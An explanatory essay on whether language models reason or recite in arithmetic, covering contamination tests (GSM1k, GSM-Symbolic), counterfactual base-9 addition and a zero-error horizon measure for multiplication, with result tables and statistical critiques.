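One common test uses new problems of a familiar kind. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on its questions and answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned from human writers who worked without AI.

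The researchers matched the new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers, so that a fall in scores wouldn't simply reflect harder problems. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.

Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised it. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

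Even the models that seemed to have memorised old problems could solve new ones. Microsoft's Phi-2 dropped by 6% on GSM1k, a set of new problems, but still got over half of them right. A model that had only memorised answers would have got almost none right, so Phi-2 had some ability, and the drop measures how much its old score overstated that ability.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. They also made versions with two extra conditions, which require more work to solve, and versions with a remark that doesn't affect the answer.

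| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The results from changing only the numbers in the problems are weak evidence for this, because the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3 hardly changed, and o1-preview solved about three fewer problems in a hundred.

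The irrelevant remarks caused more errors. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. School problems seldom mention a number that the solution doesn't need, so subtracting it is a likely continuation. The models failed to set up the right calculation, but they did the arithmetic correctly, since 88 − 5 is 83 and 44 + 58 + 83 is 185.

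The statistics are also in dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact, although it came from only 100 problems. They acknowledge that the differences are not statistically significant under another team's test, which accounts for the uncertainty in the original score.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change in performance. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. When the models wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, the size of the numbers no longer made a significant difference.

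Długosz and colleagues found a better explanation than repetition of learned patterns for all but two of the eight models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral. Phi-2 seemed to have trouble with the arithmetic itself, while a small Gemma model did better when prompted to list the given quantities before solving the problem. Similar drops in score can therefore have different causes.

All these open models had fewer than 30 billion weights, and none was recent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, in increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting material, and changes in wording and format had little effect on the stronger models. The drops from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to newer models.

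### Addition in base 9

A harder test changes the rule as well as the numbers. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine, so 47 + 35 is 83 instead of 82. Because the steps are the same as in base 10, a procedure that works for any base should do equally well in both, but memorized base-10 sums don't help where the answers differ.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tried this with two-digit sums. To make sure that a model had grasped the instruction, they also asked it which number comes next, for example after 18 in base 9, where the answer is 20. GPT-4 gave these shares of correct answers:

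| Base | Next number | Sum, no working requested | Sum, working requested | Working, after 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4's perfect score in base ten evidently didn't come from a procedure that works equally well in any base. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to ten. How often each base appears in text explains this better than how difficult each base is. The other three models that Wu and colleagues tested did much worse outside base ten. GPT-3.5, for instance, scored 100% in base ten and 6.6% in base 9 when the prompt didn't ask it to show its working.

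The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and base 11 needs an extra symbol, but those differences are much too small to explain a fall from 100% to 23.4%.

The last column rules out the opposite conclusion, that GPT-4 could only recite. Sixteen solved examples more than doubled its accuracy. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so the examples can't have supplied the answers to a random selection of them. The network must already have been able to carry out most of the procedure, and the 23.4% alone badly understates its ability.

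Wu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from longer numbers. When GPT-4 showed its working, its accuracy fell from 98.2% with two-digit numbers to 83.4% with four-digit numbers in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. But across their tasks, models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under changed ones, which suggests that part of the skill carries over. They conclude that a model can both reason and recite.

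These models date from before developers began training models to write out their working at length. The closest later evidence on arithmetic comes from the early version of o1, which did equally well on a familiar linear formula and an unfamiliar one. Unfamiliar symbols could still lower accuracy on harder tasks. *A2RBench* (2026), which tests models on abstract puzzles, found that exchanging the symbols lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 17.7 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 4.6. Both models solved only about 40% of the puzzles overall, so these results are weak evidence about two-digit addition.

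### The zero-error horizon

An average can hide mistakes on very small problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, therefore proposes a measure called the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model solves every problem. For multiplication, the size of a problem is its larger operand. If *Tₙ* contains all products of numbers from 1 to *n*, and *C* contains all the problems that the model gets right under greedy decoding with a fixed prompt, then

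$$\text{ZEH}=\max\{\,n \mid T_n\subseteq C\,\}$$

Sato asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models for all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 and told them to answer with only a number.

| Weights in the model | Correct up to 99 × 99 | Wrong answers | Zero-error horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 4,412 | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 2,360 | 20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 2,032 | 15 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 668 | 22 |
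| 14 billion | 97.1% | 287 | 26 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 140 | 33 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 141 | 42 |

The smallest model was wrong from the start, answering 2 for 1 × 1. The models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights both made no mistakes up to 20 × 20, but up to 99 × 99 one made nearly five times as many mistakes as the other. They would have scored the same on a test that stopped at 20 × 20.

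The two largest models made almost the same number of mistakes but have different horizons, because the horizon depends on where the mistakes fall. If the largest model's 141 mistakes were scattered at random, its horizon would typically be around 7. The chance that none of them would fall among the 1,764 products up to 42 × 42 would be far below one in a billion, so its mistakes must be concentrated among the larger numbers.

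Sato takes this as a sign that larger models rely less on memory and more on a procedure, whose mistakes would be on the difficult products. But a model using a memorized list would also fail mostly on larger numbers, because people write small products more often, so we can't tell from the horizon alone which method a model uses.

Sato also reports that the rank correlation between a product's frequency in a corpus of web text and whether the model answers correctly falls from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because when a model gets nearly every answer right, there is little variation for frequency to explain. The wrong answers are more informative. In the largest model, 90% of them are off by a multiple of ten no greater than 100, compared with 58% in the smallest. For example, the model with 32 billion weights answered 1006 for 34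 × 29, when the correct answer is 986. A mistake like this suggests calculation, but it could come equally well from long multiplication or from combining a correct last digit with a poor estimate of the product's size.

GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126, meaning that it correctly answered all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126. It then gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. One wrong digit is far too little evidence to conclude that the model can't multiply. But the correct answers don't show that it can multiply numbers of any length, since even the most capable models tested in July 2026 could not solve five-digit products without writing out the steps.

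On other tasks, GPT-5.2 failed much earlier. It misjudged whether 11000 contains an even or odd number of ones, and whether a string of 11 brackets was balanced. In January 2026 its reasoning version often got a similar bracket puzzle wrong. Both problems look easier than many that the model solves, such as writing code to simulate fluids. How hard a problem seems to a person is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model will solve it, so it is risky to generalise from success or failure on one kind of task to another.

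The horizon has weaknesses as a measure of skill. A single mistake can lower it drastically, though Sato presents this sensitivity as an advantage where one mistake can do serious harm, as in a financial system. The horizon also varies with the prompt. Across five wordings, the largest Qwen2.5 model's horizon ranged only from 40 to 45, but the 14-billion-parameter model's ranged from 26 to 43.

A random sample can't replace such a search. If a model correctly answers 300 randomly chosen products of two three-digit numbers, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. But that rate would mean about 8,100 wrong answers among the 810,000 possible pairs, and some could involve numbers just above 100.
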